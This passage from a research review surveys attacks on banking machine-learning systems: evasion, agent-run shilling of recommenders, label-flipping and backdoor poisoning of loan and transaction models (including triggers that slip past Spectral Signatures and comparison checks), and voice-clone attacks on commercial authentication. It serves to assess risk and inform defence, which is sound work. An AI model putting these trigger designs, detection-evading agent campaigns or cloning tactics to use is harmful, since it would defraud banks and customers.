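The organisers then tested the leading models against attacks designed with two of them. The table gives the ROC AUC.

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack designed on the neural network | Attack designed on boosted trees |
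|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Same network, averaged over nine random samples of the history | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Several boosted-tree models with a filter for suspicious transactions | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Each attack badly damaged the model used to design it and barely affected the other. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the best defence is to keep the model secret. Secrecy protects a bank against customers but not against the employees who maintain the model. The contest was also easier for attackers than real life in one way, because a real customer would have to plan all ten changes before making the purchases.

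Fraud detectors also use transaction histories, and attackers who try to evade them are spending someone else's money. *FRAUDability* (2023), a study of which customers are easiest to defraud, tested an attack that chose payments to delay detection. It reports that the attack succeeded in inserting payments about 93 per cent of the time. The figures imply a rate of about 36 per cent for a criminal who guessed the customer's usual amounts and 24 per cent for one who picked amounts at random.

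### Fake customers

Someone who wants to promote a product to everyone can create fake customers who appear to like it. Suppose 1,000 people hold a certain savings account, of whom 150 bought fund B and 120 bought fund C. An app that recommends the more popular fund among account holders will recommend B. If 31 fake customers open the savings account and buy C, then C leads by 151 buyers to 150, and the app recommends it to the whole group. The fakes make up 3 per cent of that group but perhaps a tiny share of the bank's customers. Promoting a fund with only 20 buyers in the same way would take 131 fakes.

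In a shilling attack, an attacker adds fake customer activity to a recommender's training data to promote a chosen product. Researchers usually measure the attack's success as the share of real customers whose list of top K products includes the promoted one. *SemanticShield* (2025), which proposes using a language model to audit recommenders for such attacks, describes the attacker's task as two nested problems. The inner problem is training the recommender on real and fake activity together, and the outer problem is choosing the fake activity that makes the trained recommender rank the product highest. Solving both exactly would mean retraining a model for every set of fakes the attacker considers, so attackers use shortcuts.

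Nguyen and colleagues avoid retraining by having an AI agent run each fake account and another agent coordinate them. The agents learn only from the recommendations their own accounts receive. When the platform seems to be ignoring their activity, the coordinator slows the campaign or leaves some accounts idle. According to the paper, this promoted products more effectively than earlier attacks and did less harm to the other recommendations. A bank that monitored only the overall quality of its recommendations would therefore get little warning.

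Other recent work tries to make the fake profiles look real. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates profiles with a diffusion model, a type of model also used to produce synthetic images. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) adds the extra information a recommender may hold about each user. For a bank, this could include age and income, which are harder to invent because the bank may have checked them.

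The number of fake users needed is the main obstacle to using these attacks on a bank. Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI reports that, in the experiment on cloud software services mentioned earlier, the promoted service appeared 127 per cent more often in the top 50 when the attack had a 10 per cent budget of forged users. If that budget means one fake for every ten real users, an attacker would need 100,000 fake accounts at a bank with a million customers, and each would have to pass an identity check. Promoting a product to a small group, as in the fund example, would take far fewer.

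Most research on shilling uses film ratings and retail purchases, where new accounts cost almost nothing. Banks have fewer products than film services, and eligibility rules stop them from offering some products to everyone. Shilling would transfer more easily to the cash-back offers that shops advertise in banking apps. Clicking on an offer is free, and a shop has a clear reason to pay people with genuine accounts a small amount to do it.

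### How false labels move a boundary

Nobody has to label clicks by hand, but somebody has to decide which past payments were fraudulent before a bank can train a fraud model. In a hypothetical example, a simple model groups payments by amount and blocks payments in any group where more than 20 per cent of past payments were labelled as fraud. Someone then relabels 12 frauds of between £400 and £600 as genuine.

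| Amount | Past payments | Actual frauds | Frauds labelled after tampering | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) | Allow | Allow |
| £200 to £400 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) | Allow | Allow |
| £400 to £600 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 18 (18%) | Block | Allow |
| Over £600 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 (50%) | Block | Block |

The boundary has moved from £400 to £600. On similar future payments, the model would catch 25 of 95 frauds instead of 55, although only 12 of the 1,350 labels are false. Relabelling 12 frauds at random would usually remove about four from the £400 to £600 group. That would leave the group's fraud rate at about 26 per cent and the decision unchanged.

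Real models use many features, but choosing carefully which labels to flip can still matter. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on models that predict market prices, in which Gallagher and colleagues reversed the buy and sell labels on the 10 per cent of samples that made the least profit in a simulation. The retrained model's losses rose by more than 130 per cent. Random flipping was enough to badly weaken the insurance-fraud model described earlier. The damage from false labels therefore depends on the model and the data as well as on how many labels are false.

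Banks retrain fraud models regularly, so an attacker can also corrupt the training data gradually. Zeng and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious records before each update. The error rate was 0.21 per cent after five rounds and 0.73 per cent after ten, but reached 30 per cent after 15. A bank that compares each new model only with the previous one could miss the early part of such a drift.

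A criminal may be able to poison the training data without access to the labels. If a bank treats every undisputed payment as genuine, a fraud that nobody notices enters the training data labelled as genuine. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) used data from two real banks to test poisoning attacks designed for the constraints of fraud detection. The attacks worked even when the attacker knew very little about the detector. But the criminal still risks being caught while the poisoning is under way. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detectors caught the attack 55 to 91 per cent of the time in the black-box tests.

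### Backdoors in loan and transaction models

False labels can make a model worse for everyone, which the bank may eventually notice, but a backdoor affects only records that contain the attacker's trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in several types of model, using a set of about 589,000 loan records and three other public data sets. They put the trigger into a small share of the training records and, in most tests, gave those records the label the attacker wanted. The attack is also known as Tabdoor.

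The simplest trigger was a single feature with a value outside its normal range, which a bank could catch with a basic check. A more realistic one combined three common values that never occurred together in the clean data. Poisoning up to 3 per cent of records usually gave this trigger a success rate close to 100 per cent. For the loan data, 3 per cent would be almost 17,700 records if the attacker could reach the whole set. Accuracy on unaltered records barely changed, but on the loan data it was only 66 or 67 per cent before poisoning, so that experiment shows control over a fairly weak model.

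XGBoost's boosted trees were vulnerable too, even though trees had resisted small changes to loan records better than neural networks in some of the evasion tests. A tree can learn a rule about an unusual combination of values as easily as any other rule.

Pleiter and colleagues also poisoned records without changing labels, adding the trigger only to records that already had the outcome they wanted. On the loan data, this took about twice as many poisoned records. Checking labels against actual repayments would not expose such an attack.

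The trigger features were chosen mainly for how much they influenced the model, not for whether a borrower could change them. The success rates therefore measure how often the attack works once the trigger is in the application, but don't measure how easily an applicant could put it there.

A successor has the same limitation to a greater degree. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, look for a single set of changes that can be added to any record. Since nobody can add 0.3 to "Visa", they first give each category a number based on how often it occurs:

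r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in that category and c_max is the number in the most common one. If a data set has 101 Visa cards, 61 Mastercards and one card of another type, the three card types become 0, 0.4 and 1. A further step gives different numbers to categories that are equally common. The attacker can then calculate a trigger across all the features at once and convert the numbers back into categories.

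CatBack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time on five data sets, including in a test on a commercial service. It also got past the Spectral Signatures defence in over 78 per cent of cases, even in the settings least favourable to the attacker. Spectral Signatures looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside the model. Pleiter and colleagues had found it the most effective of the three defences they tried. But Tajalli and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the entire training set, and their trigger may change features that no applicant controls.

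Ermilova and colleagues planted a trigger in transaction histories by adding one or two rare types of purchase to the end of 10 per cent of the histories used for training and reversing those histories' labels. They tested models that predict whether customers will leave, their age group and their marital status. Someone who knew the trigger could activate it by making those purchases.

They also considered a bank that compares a new model's answers with those of a trusted one before using it. One version of the attack changed only the numbers representing two rare purchase types, so the two models had the same accuracy on unaltered histories. On the marital status task, the backdoor worked for 82 to 86 per cent of histories. On the other two tasks, the rate ranged from 41 to 76 per cent depending on the model, with chance at 50 per cent.

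Another version contained a detector that switched to a second set of answers when it found the trigger. It gave the attacker's answer 95 to almost 100 per cent of the time, but it was less well hidden because, on clean histories, it agreed with the trusted model for only 71 to 89 per cent of customers. An inspector could also see the extra components, whereas the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns backdoors that no feasible test can find. All the clean models were weak, with accuracies of 55 to 64 per cent on data split almost equally between two classes, so a bank might not have used them.

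### A poisoned voice check

In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) tested poisoning on a voice system that detects pops, the small bursts of breath in sounds such as "p". A live speaker's breath hits the microphone, but a recording played through a loudspeaker loses much of this detail. They added artificial pops to some of the fake recordings used for training, and report that accuracy fell from 69 to 14 per cent after they poisoned 20 per cent of the training data.

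The comparison exaggerates the damage because the two figures come from models trained on different sets. The 69 per cent figure is for a model trained on 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes. The attack experiment used 2,580 of each, and a clean model trained on a set of that size was only 37.5 per cent accurate.

| Training data | Fakes rejected | Genuine recordings accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
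| Full set, clean | 68.7% | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| Equal numbers, clean | 39.4% | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Equal numbers, random labels flipped | 39.0% | 21.3% | 37.2% |
| Equal numbers, artificial pops | 4.1% | 100% | 14.0% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 37.5 and 14 per cent. Even 37.5 per cent is worse than guessing, since the clean model rejected almost four out of five genuine speakers. About 90 per cent of the test recordings were fake, so a system that rejected every caller would have been 90 per cent accurate. The poisoned model accepted almost every caller.

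The attack still raised the share of fakes accepted from 61 to 96 per cent, whereas flipping labels at random changed almost nothing. Jamdar and Belman altered a fifth of the fakes, or about 516 recordings, which is closer to 10 per cent of the smaller training set than the 20 per cent they state. But the model worked so badly before the attack that it is a poor guide to how a bank's system would respond. They also had to rebuild the voice check because its inventors had not published their code.

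### Who could reach the training data

These experiments give the attacker very different kinds of access. The table lists people around a bank who might have it.

| Attack | Access assumed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Added purchases, Fursov and colleagues | An account and similar customer data for a substitute model | A customer helped by an analyst or data vendor |
| Changed transactions with full access, Zaytsev and colleagues | The model itself | A developer or model supplier |
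| Fake customers, Nguyen and colleagues | Many accounts and the offers they receive | An outside group or a seller of the promoted product |
| Backdoor in loan data, Pleiter and colleagues | Part of the training data, with or without labels | A data vendor, labelling contractor or outside trainer |
| Backdoor hidden from comparison, Ermilova and colleagues | The training process and the model's parameters | A developer or model supplier |
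| Artificial pops, Jamdar and Belman | Training recordings and knowledge of the voice check | A voice-data vendor or model supplier |

A fraud analyst who closes a few dozen cases a day could falsify 12 labels fairly easily, but not thousands of loan records. Small, targeted changes are therefore the more realistic risk from one employee. A labelling contractor handles far more cases and may see little of what happens to them afterwards. The bank could give some cases to two contractors and compare their labels, which would expose many false ones unless the contractors worked together.

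A data vendor usually supplies features while the bank records the outcomes, so the vendor could use a poisoning attack that needs no false labels, provided it also knew which borrowers had repaid. A model supplier depends least on others because it can alter the training data, the training process and the finished model, though someone must still submit an input containing the trigger.

Some labels are also harder to falsify than others. A default label comes from months of missed payments, so changing it means altering the bank's accounts or failing to pay. Loan officers mostly influence the details entered at the start. A fraud label often depends on a customer's complaint and an analyst's judgement, and a single click may be enough to produce a label for interest in a product.

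## Tests against commercial and production systems

The experiments described so far mostly used models that researchers had built or downloaded. Few researchers have attacked the software that banks buy, and even fewer a system in live use. Apart from the Homeland Security tests of face matchers and document validators, the published tests mainly concern a fraud detector, cheque-reading software and voice log-ins. Their success rates range from 14 to 98 per cent, and the attackers' level of access also varied widely.

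### A fraud detector in live use

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony first attacked a model trained on public data and then a real system. The public data consisted of 1,000 German loan applications, 300 of them rated risky. The team trained an XGBoost model to refuse risky applications, then used three attacks designed for images to try to reverse 82 of its correct refusals.

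At first, all three attacks failed on every loan application because they assumed the wrong threshold. They stopped once the estimated risk fell below 0.5, but the model refused anyone above 0.192. When Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded every time, even when the altered records had to be valid and four fields, including age and credit history, had to stay fixed.

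The 100 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, normally begin with a successful input: they start from a record that the model already accepts and move it closer to the refused one. How much of an application the attacks have to change is more informative. Cartella and colleagues assumed that a loan officer would check ten of the 20 fields, and they made the attacks avoid those fields where possible. Their reported totals work out at two to five checked fields changed per application, depending on the attack. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

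For the production test, Cartella and colleagues built a substitute model, altered fraudulent transactions to fool it, and submitted 44 of them to the real system. The real model gave 35 of these a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only six, or 13.6 per cent, without sending them to a human reviewer. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5 to 27 per cent. Reviewers may also have missed some of the other 38, but the team doesn't report what happened to them.

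The attack assumed access to the training data, which an employee might have but an ordinary criminal would not. A limit on attempts would have given little protection, because the attacker did all the preparation on the substitute model. Cartella and colleagues expect the attack to succeed more often if it aims for a lower score on the substitute, which would leave a margin for differences between the two models. They kept all details of the real system confidential, including what it was used for, and said they had begun to study defences.

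### Cheques that software reads twice

For *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. Banks use it to process deposits made by phone. The software first converts the photograph of the cheque to pure black and white, so an attacker can only flip a pixel from one to the other, not darken it slightly. A black dot on white paper is easy to see, so the researchers flipped only pixels at the edges of pen strokes, where a change looks like a slightly rough line.

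One classifier reads the amount in digits and another reads it in words. The software flags the cheque if they disagree or if either one's confidence is too low. An attacker can change a 4 to a 7 by altering a few pixels, and the result is still a valid amount, but he also has to make the second classifier read "four hundred one" as "seven hundred one".

It is also hard to find a wrong amount that both classifiers might accept. Each classifier returns only its few highest-scoring amounts, and the two lists may share only the true amount. The attack first reduces both classifiers' confidence in the true amount. It then picks the wrong amount for which the lower of the two scores is highest, and alters the image further to raise both scores. In this invented example, the cheque is for $401.

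| Wrong amount | Confidence from digits | Confidence from words | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $407 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $701 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $901 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The attacker would choose $701, although each classifier on its own is more likely to make a different mistake.

The attack made the software misread the amount on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1 per cent). It read one cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80 per cent confidence in both readings. Against models that read only digits, including one trained on amounts from real Uruguayan cheques, the basic attack succeeded almost every time. The software also differed from these models in other ways, so the second reading may not explain the whole gap.

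In about three-quarters of the successful attacks, both classifiers gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50 per cent. These attacks changed an average of 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. They needed an average of 1,615 queries for the digits and 8,757 for the words. No bank would let a customer submit one cheque 10,000 times, but an attacker with his own licensed copy of the software could use it to prepare the image, then submit the cheque once.

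Balkanski and colleagues tested cheque-reading software, not a bank's deposit service. Tiny changes to a cheque image might not survive printing and photographing, so they suggest feeding the altered file to the banking app instead of a photo. A check that the image came from a real camera might stop this injection attack. The fraud would also be easy to trace, because the money goes into a named account and anyone who looks at the image can see that the cheque is for $401. The researchers do not name the software's suppliers or report a reply from them.

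### Amazon's Voice ID

Amazon Connect Voice ID let call centres check a caller's voice against an enrolled voiceprint. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, tested it with 474 cloned recordings of 48 people, having listened to a few thousand clones from a research collection and kept only good ones. Voice ID accepted 69 per cent of the unaltered clones because it had no countermeasure against synthetic speech at the time.

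Kassis and Hengartner developed a way to remove signs of synthesis, such as unnaturally silent pauses, from cloned voices. This did not improve attacks on Voice ID alone, which accepted 65 per cent of the altered clones. The method was meant to fool countermeasures, so they paired Voice ID and four other verifiers with each of 14 countermeasures from published research. The caller also had to speak a phrase that speech-recognition software could transcribe correctly. The table gives the estimated success rate of attacks on four of the 70 pairs.

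| Verifier and countermeasure | Plain clone, six attempts | Altered clone, three attempts | Altered clone, six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research verifier with MCG | 0.0 | 90.1 | 99.0 |
| Voice ID with SSNet | 8.7 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Voice ID with WAV2VEC | 8.7 | 8.6 | 16.5 |
| Voice ID with LCNN | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The widely quoted 99 per cent comes from the first row, which does not involve a commercial product. The Voice ID result depended almost entirely on the countermeasure. A bank that added LCNN would have been far safer than one that added SSNet, even though SSNet had made fewer errors in an earlier benchmark of ordinary fakes.

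Kassis and Hengartner calculated these rates from single attempts:

success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

P is the share of recordings that fooled both the verifier and the countermeasure, multiplied by 0.86 to allow for transcription errors. For the first row, P is about 0.54, and the chance of at least one success in six attempts is 0.99. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the attack always worked for some customers and never for others, the chance would stay at 0.54 even after six attempts. Kassis and Hengartner argue that an attacker can keep making new clones with different programs and recordings. That should raise the chance above 0.54, but probably not to 0.99.

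The University of Waterloo's press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* gives different success rates against Amazon Connect: 10 per cent for one four-second attack and over 40 per cent in less than 30 seconds. Six such attacks would take 24 seconds, and with P = 0.10 the formula gives 47 per cent, so the second figure may also have been calculated rather than measured. The release does not give the number of voices tested or explain why 10 per cent is so much lower than the paper's 65 per cent.

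One possible reason is that Amazon added a countermeasure after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings. Kassis later got past it, according to Biometric Update's *PhD student uses deepfake to pass popular voice authentication*. Their paper did not test the countermeasure, leaving that to future work.

The researchers also sent the recordings over a telephone network to a call line they had set up on Amazon Connect, then ran the received audio through the countermeasures. WAV2VEC, the best of them, accepted 6.0 per cent of the altered clones, compared with 11.6 per cent when it received the audio directly. SSNet still accepted 57 per cent.

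These countermeasures came from research because commercial ones are not publicly accessible. Kassis and Hengartner contacted suppliers, including Aculab and ID R&D, but received no reply.

### Microsoft's speaker verification

The attack by Kamel and colleagues that alters the faintest parts of a cloned recording succeeded 98 per cent of the time against Microsoft's Azure speaker-verification service. The service returned a score as well as a decision. As in their other tests, the attacker had up to 300 trials with each recording, 100 in each of three modes, and stopped at the first success.

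Kamel and colleagues don't report how many trials a typical success took, so it is hard to predict how much a lockout after three failures would lower the success rate. If trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 98 per cent success rate over 300 trials would imply a 1.3 per cent chance of success per trial and about a 4 per cent chance within three trials. If Azure accepted most clones at the first attempt, as Voice ID did, the lockout would make little difference.

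The second possibility is plausible. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* states that the service was not meant to distinguish a live speaker from an imitation or a recording. A bank would have needed a separate countermeasure, and the 98 per cent figure is for Azure alone. Azure's recall in the same test was 0.76, which implies that it rejected about a quarter of genuine recordings. It therefore accepted a higher share of attacks than of genuine recordings, although each attack had many more chances to succeed. Kamel and colleagues report no response from Microsoft.

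### A journalist's call to Lloyds

In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in the UK, as he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the clone by uploading five minutes of recorded speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. According to Futurism, the automated line asked for his date of birth, which he typed in, and then for the phrase "my voice is my password", which the clone spoke.

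The clone worked only after Cox made adjustments. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, he had the software read a longer text to get a more natural rhythm. A single success can't give a success rate, but unlike the tests of Voice ID and Azure, Cox's used a bank's live telephone line. A stranger would also have needed Cox's date of birth, though many people's dates of birth are easy to find.

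Lloyds had described the system on its website as safe and compared a customer's voice to a fingerprint. The bank kept the system after the test, and in early 2026 it was still inviting customers to enrol on its *Voice ID* page, telling them they would not need to remember extra security information.

### Withdrawals from the market

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, closed Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Microsoft announced that it would retire speaker recognition in Azure on 30 September 2025. Access was already limited to registered customers with approved uses, and Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* states that the company had paused new registrations. Google removed references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is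 Retreating* (2025).

There is little direct evidence that the researchers' tests caused the withdrawals. AWS said only that it had decided "after careful consideration". In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand blamed a lack of expertise and investment. Matt Smallman, another consultant, told Mitchell that Amazon's and Google's products lacked the detection of synthetic speech that leading banks needed. He thought the growing risk of an embarrassing breach had made it easier for both companies to leave a market that was small for them.

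Voice authentication is still on sale. Amazon directed its customers to Pindrop, a specialist supplier, and let them transfer their callers' enrolled voice data. Microsoft also planned to release a new voice log-in for call centres on 15 September 2026. Its announcement, *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), lists one-time passwords as an optional extra and does not mention detection of synthetic speech. The tests of Voice ID and Azure do not show how well these replacements would resist a cloned voice.

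### From laboratory to product

The table compares each attack's success against research models with its success against a commercial or production system. The Kassis and Hengartner figures are for plain clones against verifiers alone.

| Test | Research models | Commercial or production system | Extra obstacle in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartella and colleagues | 100% | 13.6% | Attacker had only a substitute model |
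| Balkanski and colleagues | Nearly 100% on digits | 17.1% | Amount also read in words |
| Kassis and Hengartner | 60 to 100% | 69% | None |
| Kamel and colleagues | 97.5 to 100% | 98% | None |

Attack success fell by more than 80 percentage points for fraud detection and cheques but hardly at all for voice. Fraud and cheque attacks became much harder when the attacker could not refine them on the target or had to fool two classifiers at once, and the voice products tested had neither protection. A product is therefore not safer just because a large company sells it. The fraud comparison is the least exact of the four because the loan applications and the production transactions were different kinds of data.

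An attack that succeeds 14 per cent of the time could still be worthwhile. A criminal with 100 stolen cards can accept 86 refusals if the other 14 payments are large enough and the refusals don't lead the bank to him. Someone depositing cheques under his own name can risk far fewer failures.

There are few such tests, partly because access is difficult. Balkanski and colleagues needed a licence and paid a significant price for each query, while Microsoft restricted who could use its service. Probing a live bank without permission could also be a crime, so outsiders mostly test their own accounts or products they can rent. A bank can test its own system, but it has good reasons to keep any weakness secret, as Cartella and colleagues did.

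Secrecy and selective publication make the overall failure rate hard to estimate. A bank that finds a serious weakness may not disclose it, and researchers who fail to fool a product may not publish the result. Products also change quickly. Amazon altered Voice ID after the researchers' report and later withdrew the service, so nobody can now repeat the original test.

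## Field evidence on what applicants and loan officers do

Applicants and loan officers can change a credit decision by entering false information, without computing a gradient. An applicant can round up her savings, and an officer can enter different figures for her expenses until the software approves the loan. Economists have looked for this behaviour in lenders' records and, in Kenya, have paid people to do it. The records rarely show which changes were dishonest, since a higher income on a second attempt could be a lie, a corrected typing error or a pay rise. Each study therefore has to look for a pattern that honest people would be unlikely to produce.

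### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya and many other countries offer small loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how people respond to such scores. At the time, an estimated 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had one of these loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid cash rewards instead. They enrolled 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, asked about their income and other characteristics, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use.

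Each week, the researchers randomly assigned participants either a fixed payment or a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn, while the rest learned only what the app was predicting.

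Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so participants who cut back on texts to earn the reward were gaming the rule. Random assignment rules out other explanations, such as a holiday week in which everyone makes more calls. Few studies of real loans can separate gaming from genuine improvement this clearly.

To estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, Björkegren and colleagues assume that effort grows with the square of the change. Someone who earns β cents per action and adds d actions a week gains

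βd − c·d²/(2γ)

Here c measures how hard the behaviour is to change, and γ measures the person's ability to game the rule. The gain is largest at d = γβ/c. For texts sent, c is estimated at 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would lead someone with γ = 1 to send about 29 more texts a week. She would earn 29 cents for effort that costs her the equivalent of 14 cents under the model.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
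|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives estimates of the cost c for 64 behaviours. For one extra second of average call length, c is about 3.1 million. That probably means the experiment detected no response, because the method pushes cost estimates upwards where the data are weak. Even the figure for texts is uncertain. A direct comparison found 24.5 more texts for each extra cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1. Taken together, though, the responses to the rewards were far too consistent to be due to chance.

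Some participants also changed behaviour they were not directly paid for. Those paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call.

### The ordinary rule and the manipulation-aware rule

For the ordinary rule, Björkegren and colleagues used LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. It chose the weights that best predicted each characteristic from normal phone use. Their manipulation-aware rule applied strategic classification, so it allowed for people's responses. With a single feature, it looks for the α and β that minimise

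the average over all people of [ y − α − β(x + γβ/c) ]²

where y is the payment a person should receive and x is her normal behaviour. The ordinary rule leaves out γβ/c, the change that the rule itself causes.

Gaming does little harm to predictions if everyone does it equally. Suppose a rule pays 2 cents per call and everyone responds by making four more calls. Each person gains 8 cents, and lowering the rule's constant term by 8 cents cancels the effect. But if half the people have ten times the gaming ability of the rest, they make 40 more calls and gain 80 cents, so no single correction suits both groups. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found behaviour about twice as easy to change as people at the 10th.

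The ordinary income rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The manipulation-aware rule cut the weight on texts sent by nearly three-quarters, because texts are easy to change, but the weight on calls by only 13 per cent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts.

The table gives the typical error in each payment, in US dollars, calculated as the square root of the average squared error. The last two columns combine income with the other characteristics the researchers tried to predict, such as intelligence and marital status.

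| Condition | Income, ordinary | Income, aware | All, ordinary | All, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without gaming | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule secret | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Across all characteristics, disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. When the manipulation-aware rule was disclosed, its error was only 9 per cent higher than the secret ordinary rule's. The manipulation-aware rule's advantage over the disclosed ordinary rule was statistically significant for all characteristics combined but not for income alone, where each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations. People also had little to gain from manipulating the income rule. At the estimated costs, someone with γ = 1 who knew the ordinary rule could have added only about 5 cents to an average payment of $3.34.

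Participants who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. About 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, compared with about a quarter when participants could see the rule. Secrecy therefore worked over a single week, but participants had little chance to learn by trial and error.

The rewards were similar in size to small digital loans, but nobody had to repay them, so the experiment provides no evidence about default. Payments also rose smoothly with the score, whereas lenders usually set a cut-off, which gives applicants just below it the strongest reason to cheat. The scores were also poor predictors even without manipulation, since phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income.

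The researchers also made gaming easier than it would be for most borrowers. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report that they used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with participants at enrolment, to imitate what borrowers might learn over time.

A lender copying the method would need its own estimates of c. Asking people to guess c is cheaper than running an experiment, but the guesses of 171 respondents had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates, compared with 0.75 in the earlier version. In a simulation, a rule based on the guesses reduced error about four-fifths as much as the experimentally based rule when predicting income, but did not reduce it when predicting intelligence.

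### Overstated assets and incomes

Applicants for ordinary loans can misreport a figure without changing their behaviour. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) looked for this in US home loans by comparing how many borrowers reported assets just above and just below round numbers. If everyone reported honestly, the two counts should be about equal. In an invented example, 120 borrowers report slightly more than $100,000 and 80 report slightly less, instead of about 100 each. About 20 borrowers probably raised their figures, but the count doesn't show which ones.

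Garmaise found significantly more borrowers with reported assets just above round numbers than just below them. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, compared with an overall rate of 20 per cent. Among borrowers with unverified assets, the difference exceeded 40 points. This larger difference fits with misreporting, which should be most common where it is easiest, but lenders may also have skipped verification for borrowers who differed in other ways.

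Some of the bunching could be innocent. A borrower with $99,700 may round up without thinking, and another may save until she reaches $100,000. But neither habit obviously explains why these borrowers are so much more likely to miss payments. The false figure need not be the cause, since people who exaggerate may have less money than similar borrowers or be less willing to repay. Either way, the score understates the risk to the lender.

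Researchers can check the income reported on mortgage applications against tax records. Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, did this by US postal area for 2002 to 2005. They subtracted the growth in average income reported to the tax authority from the growth in income reported on home-purchase applications. If applicants' stated incomes rose by 25 per cent and taxed incomes by 10 per cent, the overstatement would be 15 percentage points.

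Overstatement was highest in areas with low incomes and low credit scores. These areas also had more mortgage fraud by independent measures and later had high default rates.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that home buyers are not the same people as existing residents. If richer people moved into a poor area, incomes on applications could rise faster than average taxed incomes without any dishonesty. But in the areas with high overstatement, incomes fell and poverty rose after the boom, which would not normally happen if richer people had moved in. The link to other measures of fraud also supports Mian and Sufi's interpretation. However, figures for whole areas can't show how much any one borrower's income was overstated, or whether the borrower or a broker overstated it.

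False figures can enter a loan's records after the borrower has applied. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that intermediaries selling mortgages on gave buyers false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7 to 14 per cent of loans. These loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar ones. Piskorski and colleagues conclude that the falsification probably happened late in the chain of sales. The original credit model may therefore have received correct figures, while any model later trained or run on the sale records would have received false ones.

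### Joining someone else's account

In the United States, a cardholder can add an authorized user, who may spend on the account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. The account can then appear in the user's credit record. A person with a poor record can raise her score by joining the account of someone who pays on time, a practice called piggybacking.

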